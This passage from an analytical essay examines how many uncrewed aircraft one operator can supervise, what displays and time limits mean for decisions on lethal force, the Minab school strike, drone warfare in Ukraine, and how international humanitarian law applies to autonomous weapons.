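*Transparency of Automated Combat Classification* (2014), by Tove Helldin and colleagues, reports the experiment closest to the operator's task. Fighter pilots classified objects with three displays. The first gave text about the object, the second added the software's suggested class, and the third also showed the sensor values and how they compared with past ones, including the uncertainty. The pilots classified the most objects correctly with the third display and trusted it most. They took significantly longer with either display that included the software's suggestion than with text alone, and reported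 a slightly higher workload with the third.

Other results suggest that the delay isn't inevitable. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), Joseph Mercado and colleagues, including Chen, had 30 people choose between two plans that software proposed for a group of uncrewed vehicles. When the software also showed the reasons for its recommendation and how uncertain it was, people were better at accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones, and took no longer to decide. However, a choice between two prepared plans is easier to explain briefly than an unclear shape in the dark.

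More detail can also make decisions worse. In *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Complacent Behavior* (2017), Julia Wright and colleagues tested 60 people guiding a simulated military convoy with advice from a route-planning program. The advice was good about two thirds of the time. People who saw the program's reasons did better and accepted less bad advice than people who saw none. A third group saw the reasons with further detail, including when each report had arrived, and did worse than those who saw the reasons alone. The operator near the bridge badly needs to know how old the data is, but this result suggests that adding such detail to a display could make decisions worse. Marking old data with a fading symbol may work better than printing a time that the operator has to interpret.

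*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger test, in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a statistical model. Those who could see how the model worked out each price, rather than only the result, were worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much to take in.

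Operators seem to benefit more from knowing how uncertain a system is about the case at hand than from a full account of how it works. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter had 30 flying instructors deal with icing in a flight simulator, using a diagnostic aid that was sometimes wrong. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence change from moment to moment stalled less often than those who knew only its overall reliability, and were more willing to reverse a wrong response. But such displays don't reliably improve decisions across tasks. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) and found no significant benefit from showing explanations or confidence.

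If reading the reasons takes 20 seconds a vehicle, the operator needs 140 seconds for the seven vehicles near the bridge, and the column drives nearly 1.2 kilometres in that time. Showing the reasons only for the two doubtful vehicles would cut the reading time to 40 seconds, provided the software has picked out the right two.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 teachers. According to Just Security, a preliminary American military inquiry concluded that American forces were probably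 responsible and that the cause was out-of-date intelligence.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The Times of Israel's *UN mission* reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission found the school had operated since 2016, behind a wall that separated it from the compound, with murals, signs and a playground. Amnesty International (2026) identified people in front of the building in a satellite image from December 2025. The American target database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility.

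According to the Bloomberg investigation relayed in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, analysts had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded their remarks in a system not connected to the main database. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote in a letter to the defense secretary that the military had continued to revalidate the school as a target. If each review relied on the same old entry, the repeated approvals added no new evidence, just as an infrared sensor adds none if it only duplicates the camera's data.

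NDTV also cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite imagery that didn't show the school. But commercial images from 2018 already showed a football pitch and painted walls, so the officials' imagery may have been older than reported, or somebody may have failed to recognise what it showed.

According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, CNN reported that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date. CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", and that the alerts were built into the software for developing targets. An alert about old data can't by itself prevent a strike if commanders can still approve the target.

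AI's role is less clear. American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 kinds of data. Officials told Bloomberg that the school was entered into Maven with the wrong classification and appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. Some personnel had expected the software to flag outdated information, though it is unclear why. Palantir said that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that nothing showed its software was to blame. Former officials and others who spoke to Semafor blamed human error instead, according to Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026).

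Accounts of what the language model Claude did when it worked with Maven also differ. The Decoder relays reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* states that Claude doesn't directly create targets but helps identify points of interest. Neither account establishes that Claude selected the school.

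People also had less time and help to check targets. The United States reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Central Command, which ran the attack, had cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one. No specialist from such a team reviewed the site, and such a review wasn't mandatory.

Much of this account comes from anonymous officials. The Pentagon hasn't published its findings, which investigators sent to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent. In October the Pentagon said the inquiry was continuing. Outsiders still don't know who last validated the school as a target, what that person saw on the screen, how Maven ranked the school, or whether anyone questioned the recommendation.

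Under the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April, AI would corroborate data by comparing it across several platforms. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg, in the report carried by NDTV, that software could also check targets against public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. A public map would at least be independent of the military database. But the check could have saved the school only if hurried commanders had heeded its warning, unlike the warnings they reportedly bypassed.

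## How many machines one person can direct, and in how much time

Checking a doubtful label takes time, and the operator near the bridge also has twelve aircraft to look after. Researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of machines one person can direct effectively, and in practice it has often been one. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for engineering and operations, cites a 2019 DARPA account in which military uncrewed aircraft needed at least one operator each. American civil rules also forbid one person from flying more than one small drone at a time without a waiver. *Drone-Megaddon 2026* (Krishnan and Ting, 2026), a proposal for directing drones by speech and touch, reports that small units at war usually give each drone its own operator because flying and watching several is too much for one person.

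### Counting machines by the attention they need

Suppose a machine can run unattended for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of a person's attention. The cycle lasts 140 seconds, and seven turns of 20 seconds fit into it, so one person can direct seven such machines. The general formula, which engineers first used for ground robots, is:

fan-out = (*NT* + *IT*) / *IT* = *NT*/*IT* + 1 = 120/20 + 1 = 7

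*NT* is neglect time, how long a machine can go without attention before it performs too badly. *IT* is interaction time, how long a person needs to understand the machine's problem, decide what to do and give the command.

The formula describes a perfect operator, who notices every problem at once and never has two at the same time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added two kinds of waiting. A machine may have to queue while the operator deals with another one, or it may have a problem that the operator hasn't noticed. With *WT* for the total wait, the formula becomes:

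fan-out = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1

If a machine waits five seconds in the queue and another 15 seconds for the operator to notice it, the operator can direct 120/(20 + 20) + 1 = 4 machines instead of seven.

Cummings and Mitchell present this as an upper limit, and it is a rough one. It counts waiting time as if the operator had spent it on the waiting machine. That is fair when the operator has overlooked a problem and is doing nothing, but less so when the machine is waiting because the operator is busy with another. A separate rule of thumb gives much the same answer. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. An operator with seven of these machines is busy all the time, and 70 per cent of seven is 4.9, so the limit is again four machines.

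On these figures, twelve separate aircraft are therefore far too many for one operator. Each would have to run unattended for 220 seconds with no waiting, or for 440 seconds (more than seven minutes) with the 20-second wait. Running unattended that long would be easy for an aircraft circling an empty field but hard for one following a column that may turn off the road.

### Where the waiting came from

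Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits in a simulation. Twelve people, most of them officers or officer cadets, each supervised four aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. The aircraft took off with routes and targets already planned. The operators changed the plans when something unexpected happened and, in most versions, armed and fired the weapons by hand.

The researchers compared four levels of help. The lowest was a table of times, and the next was a coloured timeline. The third also warned of busy periods and suggested ways to spread the work. In the most automated version, the computer armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

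Unnoticed problems caused 63 per cent of waiting time when the mission needed few changes and 72 per cent when it needed many. People forgot to fire, left an aircraft circling for no reason, or let one fly into a threat. Once Cummings and Mitchell included all the waits, the estimated fan-out fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the kind of help people had. Those reductions cut the ideal figure of seven machines to between two and four.

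The version that warned of busy periods did badly when the mission changed often. Its users concentrated on perfecting the schedule and lost track of the aircraft. Even the most automated version lost 36 per cent of its estimated capacity. But only three people used each version, and the simulation ran several times faster than a real strike, so the order of the causes is more useful than the exact percentages.

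The experiment couldn't separately measure the time people need to return to a problem after working on something else. Cummings and Mitchell count it as part of interaction time. At the bridge it might be the longest part, since an operator who turns from a fuel warning to a possible ambulance has to remember where the vehicle was and why its identity was uncertain.

### Directing groups

The operator can direct more aircraft by directing them in groups. Suppose six unarmed aircraft watch the road, two watch the clinics and the four armed ones wait near the bridge. The operator has three groups to direct. If each group needs 40 seconds of attention instead of 20, and the wait is still 20 seconds, the fan-out is 120/(40 + 20) + 1 = 3. One person can direct all twelve aircraft but could not take on a fourth group.

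This works only if software solves most problems inside each group. If six aircraft each needed help every two minutes, the operator would get a request about every 20 seconds and would be back to handling them individually. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes a group command that avoids this, in which the operator marks an area on a tablet and the robots spend more time in the parts where there is likely to be more to find. In a test in December 2019, hardware faults cut the team from four ground robots to two, and the same command still worked. However, two robots presumably covered the area less thoroughly than four would have, and a commander who knew only that the task was continuing might not realise this.

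Grouping also helps little when all the aircraft need attention at once. In a study of robot teams, Crandall and Cummings (2007) explicitly assume that the robots work on independent tasks. The tasks of the aircraft near the bridge are not independent, because one column on the road affects them all. If all twelve needed a separate 20-second decision when the column appeared, the last would wait 220 seconds, during which the column would drive 1.8 kilometres.

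### One commander and about a hundred robots

The largest published test of group command comes from OFFSET, a DARPA programme that ran swarms of small ground and air robots through mock towns at U.S. Army training sites. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied one of the programme's two teams during the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and concluded that one person can.

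The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the robots in a model of the town, and mostly chose tactics, such as inspecting the outside of a building. Software picked suitable robots nearby, each robot planned its own route, and an aircraft with a low battery could hand its task to another. The team had written the main plan beforehand, and the commander started its phases one by one. Julie Adams, who led the study, calls such tactics plays, as Miller and Parasuraman do, according to Oregon State University.

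The researchers measured each commander's workload with a chest strap and a microphone. Software estimated it every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise, on a scale where 60 or more counted as overload. The commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue about every ten minutes.

Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1 per cent) showed overload. Adams and colleagues give 3.2 per cent, apparently because they divided by the number of normal estimates. The longest unbroken overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds and came during a network failure, while the commander was trying to issue tactics that wouldn't go through.

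The load varied in ways the average does not show. On the day invited guests came to watch, the team launched as many vehicles as it could, and 16 per cent of the estimates in the first 35 minutes showed overload. After the guests left, the figure fell to about 5 per cent. The full count also includes sessions with only simulated robots, which the team ran in a hotel conference room because of rain, and a long stretch of one shift when nothing was flying.

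The "hundred robots" included simulated vehicles on the main days, when the team had between 81 and 93 real ones ready. The simulated vehicles never got stuck. The team had 140 real vehicles ready in only one session, when two commanders shared the work. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on the project for four years. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety and passed on instructions.

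Several measurements were also weak. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers took the visual load from a model of one person supervising one aircraft. That figure could easily be too low, because the modeled task is much simpler and looking is probably a large part of this job. The physical load, by contrast, looked higher than it was because stress raised heart rate and breathing. The noise meter also kept failing.

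Even so, the study gives good evidence that a trained specialist can keep a very large group of robots moving, and the commanders' comments suggest when they can't. One commander felt "red lined" when he couldn't trust the software to choose vehicles and had to pick them himself. During one test he had to launch only simulated aircraft from a launch area full of real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. Having to take care over each machine removed most of the advantage of commanding them as a group.

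### Moving machines and deciding on force

None of this tested whether one person can judge a hundred attacks. The organisers used printed codes, similar to the square codes on parcels, to represent enemies and civilians. A robot that read a code looked it up in a table to identify a hostile or a non-combatant. Robots then "neutralised" the hostile by Bluetooth. The commander never had to judge whether a blurred shape was an ambulance. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system with real recognition errors, or one that displayed its confidence, might add to the workload by an amount nobody has measured. Their team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor and the links unreliable.

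The work of deciding whether to use force depends on how many vehicles are on the road and how unclear it is whether they are targets, regardless of how many aircraft are overhead. If a proper look at each vehicle takes 60 seconds, the seven near the bridge take seven minutes. Another dozen aircraft might give the operator better pictures but wouldn't shorten that time by much.

If a machine waits 60 seconds while the operator examines a possible ambulance, the fan-out in the original example falls to 120/(20 + 60) + 1 = 2.5. An operator who comfortably directs seven aircraft on patrol can therefore direct only two when a decision about force arises. The commander could have one person direct the aircraft and another examine targets. But both of OFFSET's commanders said that talking to colleagues added to their own workload, and when the two shared the swarm, one found the job easier and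 the other found it harder.

A veto doesn't solve the problem either. In the most automated version of Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, the operator had 30 seconds to stop each shot. That left 7.5 seconds per aircraft if all four were ready to fire at once, and it would leave just over four seconds per vehicle for seven selected as a group. The system treated silence as consent, but the results suggest that silence often means the operator hasn't noticed.

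### Uncrewed wingmen

A pilot who directs uncrewed aircraft from a cockpit has even less attention for them, because the pilot's own aircraft needs some of it. If flying takes half of the pilot's time, only 70 seconds of each 140-second cycle are left, enough for three machines instead of seven. In combat, flying may take nearly all of the pilot's time for minutes.

Air forces have begun to try the arrangement in flight. In July 2025 the U.S. Air Force announced that the pilots of an F-16 and an F-15E had each controlled two uncrewed XQ-58A Valkyrie jets in an air-combat exercise. A month earlier, Boeing had described a test in which one operator aboard an Australian E-7A radar aircraft directed two flying MQ-28 Ghost Bats and a simulated third. That operator had the great advantage of not having to fly. These demonstrations are evidence that the links and controls work. To learn how much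 controlling the extra aircraft hurts a pilot's performance, researchers would have to measure how well the same pilots flew, noticed threats and judged targets with and without them.

Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, suggests how the work might be divided. In one of his invented cases, F-35 pilots attack enemy air defences alongside Ghost Bats. The Ghost Bats keep formation, search for radars and propose a new formation when an unexpected threat appears. The F-35 mission commander accepts the proposal, leaves the small manoeuvres to the Ghost Bats and keeps the decision on lethal force. One approval covers many movements, much as in the OFFSET method. Visser expects this arrangement to require repeated joint training and clear displays of confidence. Because he invented the case, he could assume that the recommendation was good and that the commander was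 free to consider it. A real commander might be evading a missile at that moment.

### Seconds, minutes and hours

American doctrine gives the speed of war as a reason people may have to leave the loop, but that speed varies greatly from one task to another. At sea, the horizon limits how much warning a crew gets. A radar 20 metres above the water can first detect a missile flying at five metres when it is about 28 kilometres away. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers that distance in just over 90 seconds, and one travelling at 750 metres a second takes 37. Once the slower missile is within 1.5 kilometres, where a last-ditch gun can hit it, the crew has five seconds left.

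Five seconds is too short for anyone to weigh a decision, so the captain has to make the useful judgements earlier, such as when to switch the gun on, which directions it covers and when friendly aircraft make it too dangerous to use. Most attacks on the ground allow far more time.

| Situation | Time available | What a person could judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun against an incoming missile | About 5 seconds | Almost nothing; the judgement comes when switching the gun on |
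| Patriot crew and the Tornado, 2003 | About a minute | Whether one fact contradicts the label, if the display shows it |
| The Vincennes and the airliner, 1988 | About seven minutes | Whether the aircraft is climbing, and whether it fits an airline's route |
| Column six kilometres from the bridge | Twelve minutes | What each vehicle is, with time to send an aircraft closer |
| Planned strike on a building | Hours or days | Who uses the building, what else is nearby, and whether to attack at all |

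The operator can use only part of these times before something happens. Near the bridge, the software might take a minute to build reliable tracks, and the operator another minute to notice them. If an unarmed aircraft then needs three minutes to fly low over the column and the munition needs one, six of the twelve minutes are left, which is enough to look at seven vehicles for 50 seconds each and ask the commander about the two doubtful ones.

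Time can also run out because there are too many targets. Cummings and Mitchell note that a real air strike commonly takes several hours, and planners often choose the target days before. But 1,000 targets in 24 hours, roughly the reported rate on the first day of the war with Iran, is one every 86 seconds. A single team making the final check on every target that day would have had little more time for each than the Patriot crew had. More teams could divide the list, and earlier work could shorten the check. The school in Minab had been open for about ten years and wasn't an urgent target in the way a missile is, so any hurry came from the pace the attackers had set.

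The argument for fast autonomous weapons is therefore strong when the targets are missiles and much weaker when they are buildings. A person usually has time to judge a moving column, if the radio works.

### Jamming and target selection in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has strained that condition more than any other war. Corbett, writing for the Modern War Institute, cites reports that drones cause two thirds of Russia's daily losses, so both armies have a strong reason to jam them. Krishnan and Ting add that when operators lose GPS and radio, they routinely go back from automated functions to flying by hand or steering by camera. Jamming takes away the automation that would let one person direct several machines, just when the operator is busiest.

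Connecting a drone to its operator by a thin fibre-optic cable makes the link immune to jamming. Photographs in Corbett's account show treetops draped with used cable, which is good physical evidence that the method is in use. The operator can see the drone's picture and veto the strike up to the moment of impact. But each drone trails its own cable, which tends to keep the ratio at one operator to one drone. Cables would also suit the twelve aircraft badly, because they have to circle for hours and change places.

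The other answer is onboard terminal guidance. The operator flies the drone towards a target, marks it on the video, and lets the software steer the last stretch, even if the link fails. Because a person selected the target, the weapon is semi-autonomous under the American definition. But the person can't take the decision back. A drone flying at 90 kilometres an hour needs 40 seconds to cover the last kilometre. In that time the crew of a targeted tank could get out, or the software could lose the tank behind smoke and lock onto an ambulance following it.

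Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, wrote in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from between 10 and 20 per cent to around 70 or 80. That would reduce the average number of drones an operator needs for one hit from nearly seven, at 15 per cent, to fewer than two, at 75 per cent. Testing this claim would require a log of every launch, including the failures, and companies that sell guidance kits have little reason to publish one. In July 2025 the drone-software company Auterion said that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits, which is evidence of demand but not of how often they hit or who chose the targets.

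The evidence for weapons that choose their own targets is less solid. Corbett mentions reports that Ukraine has fielded a lethal drone that recognises objects by itself, but says its full capability is unknown. Visser describes two other Ukrainian systems. Sky Sentinel reportedly finds and tracks Russian Shahed drones by itself and works out how to hit them. The other, a ground robot with a heavy machine gun, held back Russian troops for months, and a person operated it remotely throughout. Of these two systems, only the one used against machines rather than soldiers reportedly does its own targeting. Visser says the arms industry expects armed ground robots to become autonomous next, but the companies making that forecast would also be selling the robots.

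### Twelve minutes without a link

Uncrewed aircraft can work together without a link to their commander. *GURU* reports that one person supervised several cooperating aircraft in DARPA's CODE programme, whose trials included flights with communications off and GPS unavailable. The commander near the bridge has the harder task of deciding what the aircraft should be allowed to do during those twelve minutes.

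| Instruction | Military risk | Civilian risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hold: keep watching, but don't fire | The armour reaches the bridge as the link returns | The aircraft hit nobody by mistake, but the armour may reach people who are still leaving |
| Return: fly back until the link works | Nobody watches the road, and the armed aircraft are in the wrong place | The operator may decide from old pictures |
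| Continue under set limits: attack only vehicles that the operator confirmed before the failure | Any armour that arrives later gets through | A bus joins the column, two tracks swap, or a crew surrenders |

The aircraft have to follow one of these instructions without knowing how long the failure will last. Holding does little harm if the link comes back after two minutes. After ten minutes, the column is a kilometre from the bridge and the armed aircraft may have time for only one attack. The commander could allow for this with an instruction that changes over time, such as to hold for the first six minutes and then attack confirmed vehicles.

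Continuing under limits is safer than it sounds if the operator has already identified the vehicles, but the chance of at least one error grows with the number of vehicles. If the operator has confirmed five vehicles as armour, and each identification has an independent 97 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all five are armour is 86 per cent. The permission must also exclude the two possible ambulances and lapse for any vehicle that the aircraft lose sight of.

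Combining the options would probably be better. Most of the aircraft hold while one unarmed aircraft flies back with the latest pictures. If it regains the link after five kilometres, at 100 kilometres an hour, the trip takes three minutes. The operator studies the pictures for two minutes and sends the aircraft back with a decision, which it passes to the others over a short-range signal. The whole exchange takes eight minutes, by which time the column is two kilometres from the bridge and the armed aircraft have four minutes left. If the enemy also jammed the short-range signal, the plan would fail and the aircraft would have to keep holding.

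Pictures sent back to a commander must be recent to be useful. When the OFFSET commanders' network slowed down, their display was at one point at least half a minute behind the vehicles. "We were flying blind," one of them told Adams and colleagues. With that delay, a tank that appears to be 500 metres from a clinic may already be inside the 300-metre limit.

A decision that comes back with the messenger is based on pictures that are eight minutes old. A tank in those pictures is still a tank, but its distance from a clinic or a bus may have changed several times. The aircraft can measure those distances again just before firing and hold off if anything is too close. They are much less likely to recognise that the crew has stopped and is trying to surrender, and nobody can tell them while the link is down.

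## What the law asks of the person who gives the order, and who answers for errors

A commander who lets the aircraft keep attacking during a radio failure accepts that nobody can stop the attack if an ambulance joins the column. The rules that govern this choice are mostly in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and has more than 170 parties. The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties, so the treaty didn't bind them in the war in which missiles hit the school in Minab.

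Custom binds even states outside the treaty. It consists of practices that states generally follow because they believe the law requires them to. The ICRC notes that the rules on fighting are now mainly in the Protocol but also exist as custom, which covers civil wars as well as wars between states.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Article 48 requires each side always to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct its operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

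An attack can be lawful and still go against the commander's intent. An enemy tank meets both tests almost anywhere, so the law would let the aircraft go on attacking tanks after the last bus had left, when the purpose of the order no longer required it. A bridge is normally a civilian object, but it can become a military objective when enemy forces are about to cross it, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The law might therefore let the commander destroy the bridge, although the order forbids it.

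The two possible ambulances are a harder case, because the rules on doubt don't clearly cover a vehicle that might be either an armoured car or an army ambulance. Article 50 counts a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and Article 52 presumes that a place such as a school isn't in military use. Article 57 does cover the vehicles, because it requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective and doesn't have special protection, as medical vehicles do. In July 2023 the Pentagon revised its *Law of War Manual*, which now requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

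Article 51 sets the proportionality rule, which prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Both are forecasts, and the treaty gives no formula for weighing one against the other. The advantage depends on what else is happening, since destroying the first of five tanks achieves little if the other four get through. Several governments, including Britain and Germany, therefore weigh the advantage of an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for strikes that belong together, such as those on the radars of one air-defence system, but not for unrelated strikes that one aircraft makes in the same night. Lawyers disagree about whether harm to an army ambulance counts, since Article 51 refers only to civilians.

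The rule numbers in the table come from the ICRC's 2005 study of customary law. The United States criticised the study's methods but accepts distinction and proportionality as binding.

| Duty | In the Protocol | As custom | At the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguish | Articles 48, 51 and 52 | Rules 1 and 7 | Attack armour, never buses |
| Avoid excessive harm | Article 51 | Rule 14 | Let a tank go if hitting it would kill too many evacuees |
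| Verify the target | Article 57 | Rule 16 | Send an unarmed aircraft low over the two doubtful vehicles |
| Choose weapons and methods that reduce harm | Article 57 | Rule 17 | Strike the column before it reaches the buses |
| Cancel or suspend | Article 57 | Rule 19 | Break off if a target turns out to be an ambulance |
| Warn civilians | Article 57 | Rule 20 | Tell the townspeople which road to avoid, if circumstances permit |
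| Review new weapons | Article 36 | Disputed | Test the ambulance recognition before anyone relies on it |

Most of the precautions require only what is feasible, meaning practically possible in the circumstances. Quéguiner argued in the International Review of the Red Cross that they are still clear standards of conduct, and that their flexible wording allows for inevitable mistakes.

A court would judge the commander on what the commander could know at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway because he had honestly but mistakenly believed that Soviet troops were close behind him. A label that software displays on a screen can be part of what a commander reasonably believes, but how far it excuses a mistake depends on what the commander knew about the software.

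### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

Long before an attack, Article 36 requires a state that is studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The ICRC published a guide to these reviews in 2006. Lawyers disagree about whether customary law requires them, but the United States has reviewed its weapons since the 1970s.

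*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) describes an objection that would quickly settle most such reviews. Critics argue that autonomous weapons can't satisfy distinction because of their basic technical character, however carefully people use them. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (Schmitt, 2013) cites the Israeli lawyer Yoram Dinstein for the opposing point that indiscriminate use in one battle doesn't make the weapon itself indiscriminate. The four armed aircraft might be lawful over an empty desert but unlawful over a road full of evacuees.

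To be 95 per cent confident that the aircraft's software misses fewer than one ambulance in 100 in normal use, a reviewer would need to test it on about 300 ambulances and see it recognise every one. This is because software that misses exactly one in 100 has a 5 per cent chance of recognising 299 in a row (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). The test ambulances should also resemble those near the bridge and be viewed from above at night, some with mud over the red cross.

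The evidence goes out of date when the software changes. The ICRC holds that a state must review a weapon again if a modification alters how it selects or attacks targets, including when the software keeps learning. A contractor that retrains the software every month would need a new test every month. Reusing recordings of the same 300 ambulances would make these tests cheap, but engineers may eventually produce software that works well mainly on those 300. *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, an article in Homeland Security Newswire, adds that an enemy can use camouflage and deception to distort what a learning system observes, so the weapon may become less reliable after it passes its test.

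Programs that only recommend targets may escape review. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, it is unsettled whether such a program needs another review each time its supplier updates, retrains or replaces the underlying model. The aircraft could pass a careful review while the program that ranks their targets changes every few weeks without one.

### Whether a judgement before launch is enough

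Supporters of advance orders have to show that a commander can meet Article 57's duties hours before a strike. That depends partly on when an attack begins, which could be when the operator activates the aircraft or when one of the aircraft picks out a tank.

The ICRC treats each selection of a target as a separate attack that begins at activation. It compares this with a landmine treaty in which several rules on attacks apply from the moment soldiers lay a mine. On this view, the commander must assess every strike the aircraft might make in their area while they are active, and allow for foreseeable changes such as a bus breaking down. A commander can do that for ten minutes over one kilometre of road, but can hardly do it for six hours over a whole district.

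This reading partly supports the view that advance orders are enough, because the ICRC accepts that people must make the legal assessment before activation. But the ICRC also holds that advance instructions aren't sufficient on their own, since the duty to cancel or suspend an attack continues while it is under way. It wants weapons that people can monitor and switch off or, failing that, weapons that destroy or disarm themselves. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation, likewise holds that armies can't rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm and must account for changes on the ground.

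The American government also holds that only people can have legal duties, but it draws a looser conclusion. According to its *Law of War Manual*, the rules on distinction and proportionality bind people, not weapons, so a weapon that picks a target doesn't need to be capable of legal judgements as long as its user can employ it lawfully. On this view, the law also sets no fixed level of human judgement, and a commander may rely on the aircraft's sensors if that is reasonable given their test results, the place and the time available. Some military lawyers go further and argue that Article 57 requires an analysis but doesn't require a human to do it, so a machine might one day do it instead.

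The duty to cancel an attack is the hardest for supporters of advance orders to reconcile with their position. Article 57 states without qualification that an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or has special protection, or that the attack would cause excessive civilian harm. The customary rule, as the ICRC formulates it, requires each side only to do everything feasible to cancel such an attack. On that wording, a commander who can't cancel because the radio is dead doesn't break the duty, just as a gunner is not generally thought to break the law by failing to recall a shell.

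The ICRC replies that the attacker chose the weapon, and can't use the speed or isolation of an autonomous weapon as an excuse if another feasible weapon would have let a person intervene. The dispute then returns to the choice of weapon, which both sides agree the law covers. The commander near the bridge would have to explain why soldiers with anti-tank missiles, or an instruction to hold fire, wouldn't have been enough. A good explanation might be that no soldiers were free and that the tanks would otherwise have reached the buses. The comparison with a shell is also limited, because a shell flies for perhaps a minute to one place that somebody chose, while the aircraft could select targets on their own for twelve minutes.

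The words "becomes apparent" cause a second problem. Article 41 prohibits attacks on people who clearly express an intention to surrender. Suppose an aircraft's camera records a crew with raised hands in the seventh minute, but the software has no category for surrender and nobody sees the video until the link returns. On a narrow reading, the surrender hadn't become apparent to anyone, so nobody failed to act on it. An army would then benefit from building aircraft that recognise and report as little as possible. On a wider reading, the army would be responsible for acting on what its sensors recorded, so designers would have to make the aircraft stop an attack when it detects signs of surrender. The treaty doesn't settle which reading is right, but the experts who will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, after the November talks that Anews described, could.

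A judgement before launch can therefore satisfy the duties to verify and weigh harm if it covers few possible strikes over a short time. It can't replace the duty to cancel, but a commander can prepare for that duty by setting the aircraft to hold fire if they lose sight of a vehicle or anything unexpected comes near it.

### The order before and after the link fails

The two readings lead to the same answer at most points in the night.

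| Situation | If judgement must stay close to the attack | On the American reading |
|---|---|---|
| Before take-off | The commander must be able to foresee every strike the order permits | The commander must take care that suits the road, the software and the threat |
| Link working | The operator checks the two doubtful vehicles and can call off each strike | The operator checks the two doubtful vehicles if it is feasible |
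| Link down, aircraft holding | No new attack begins | No new attack begins |
| Link down, attacking five confirmed vehicles | A person chose the targets, but losing the power to cancel needs a strong reason | Lawful if the checks were sound and little was likely to change in twelve minutes |
| Link down, attacking any armour | Indiscriminate if ambulances or buses could foreseeably trigger a strike | Depends on the known error rate, the traffic and what the commander expected to gain |
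| Link restored | The operator must stop an attack on anything that has turned out to be an ambulance | The operator must stop an attack on anything that has turned out to be an ambulance |

The sharpest disagreement is over attacking any armour. The ICRC gives nearly the same case as an example of an indiscriminate attack, in which a weapon is set to engage a type of military vehicle where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. An American lawyer could also judge an attack on a road full of buses indiscriminate, but would base that judgement on how often the software mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones. The same lawyer would probably allow the attack if one civilian car an hour used the road and the software had a tested error rate of one in 1,000.

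A similar situation may already have occurred. Homeland Security Newswire relays a June 2026 report claiming that ten Ukrainian drones attacked on their own after losing their link. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said that the drones used onboard AI to find their targets and reportedly killed Russian soldiers. His is the only account, and we can't tell from it what the drones would have done if one of those soldiers had been wounded or had raised his hands.

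### The argument that nobody may be to blame

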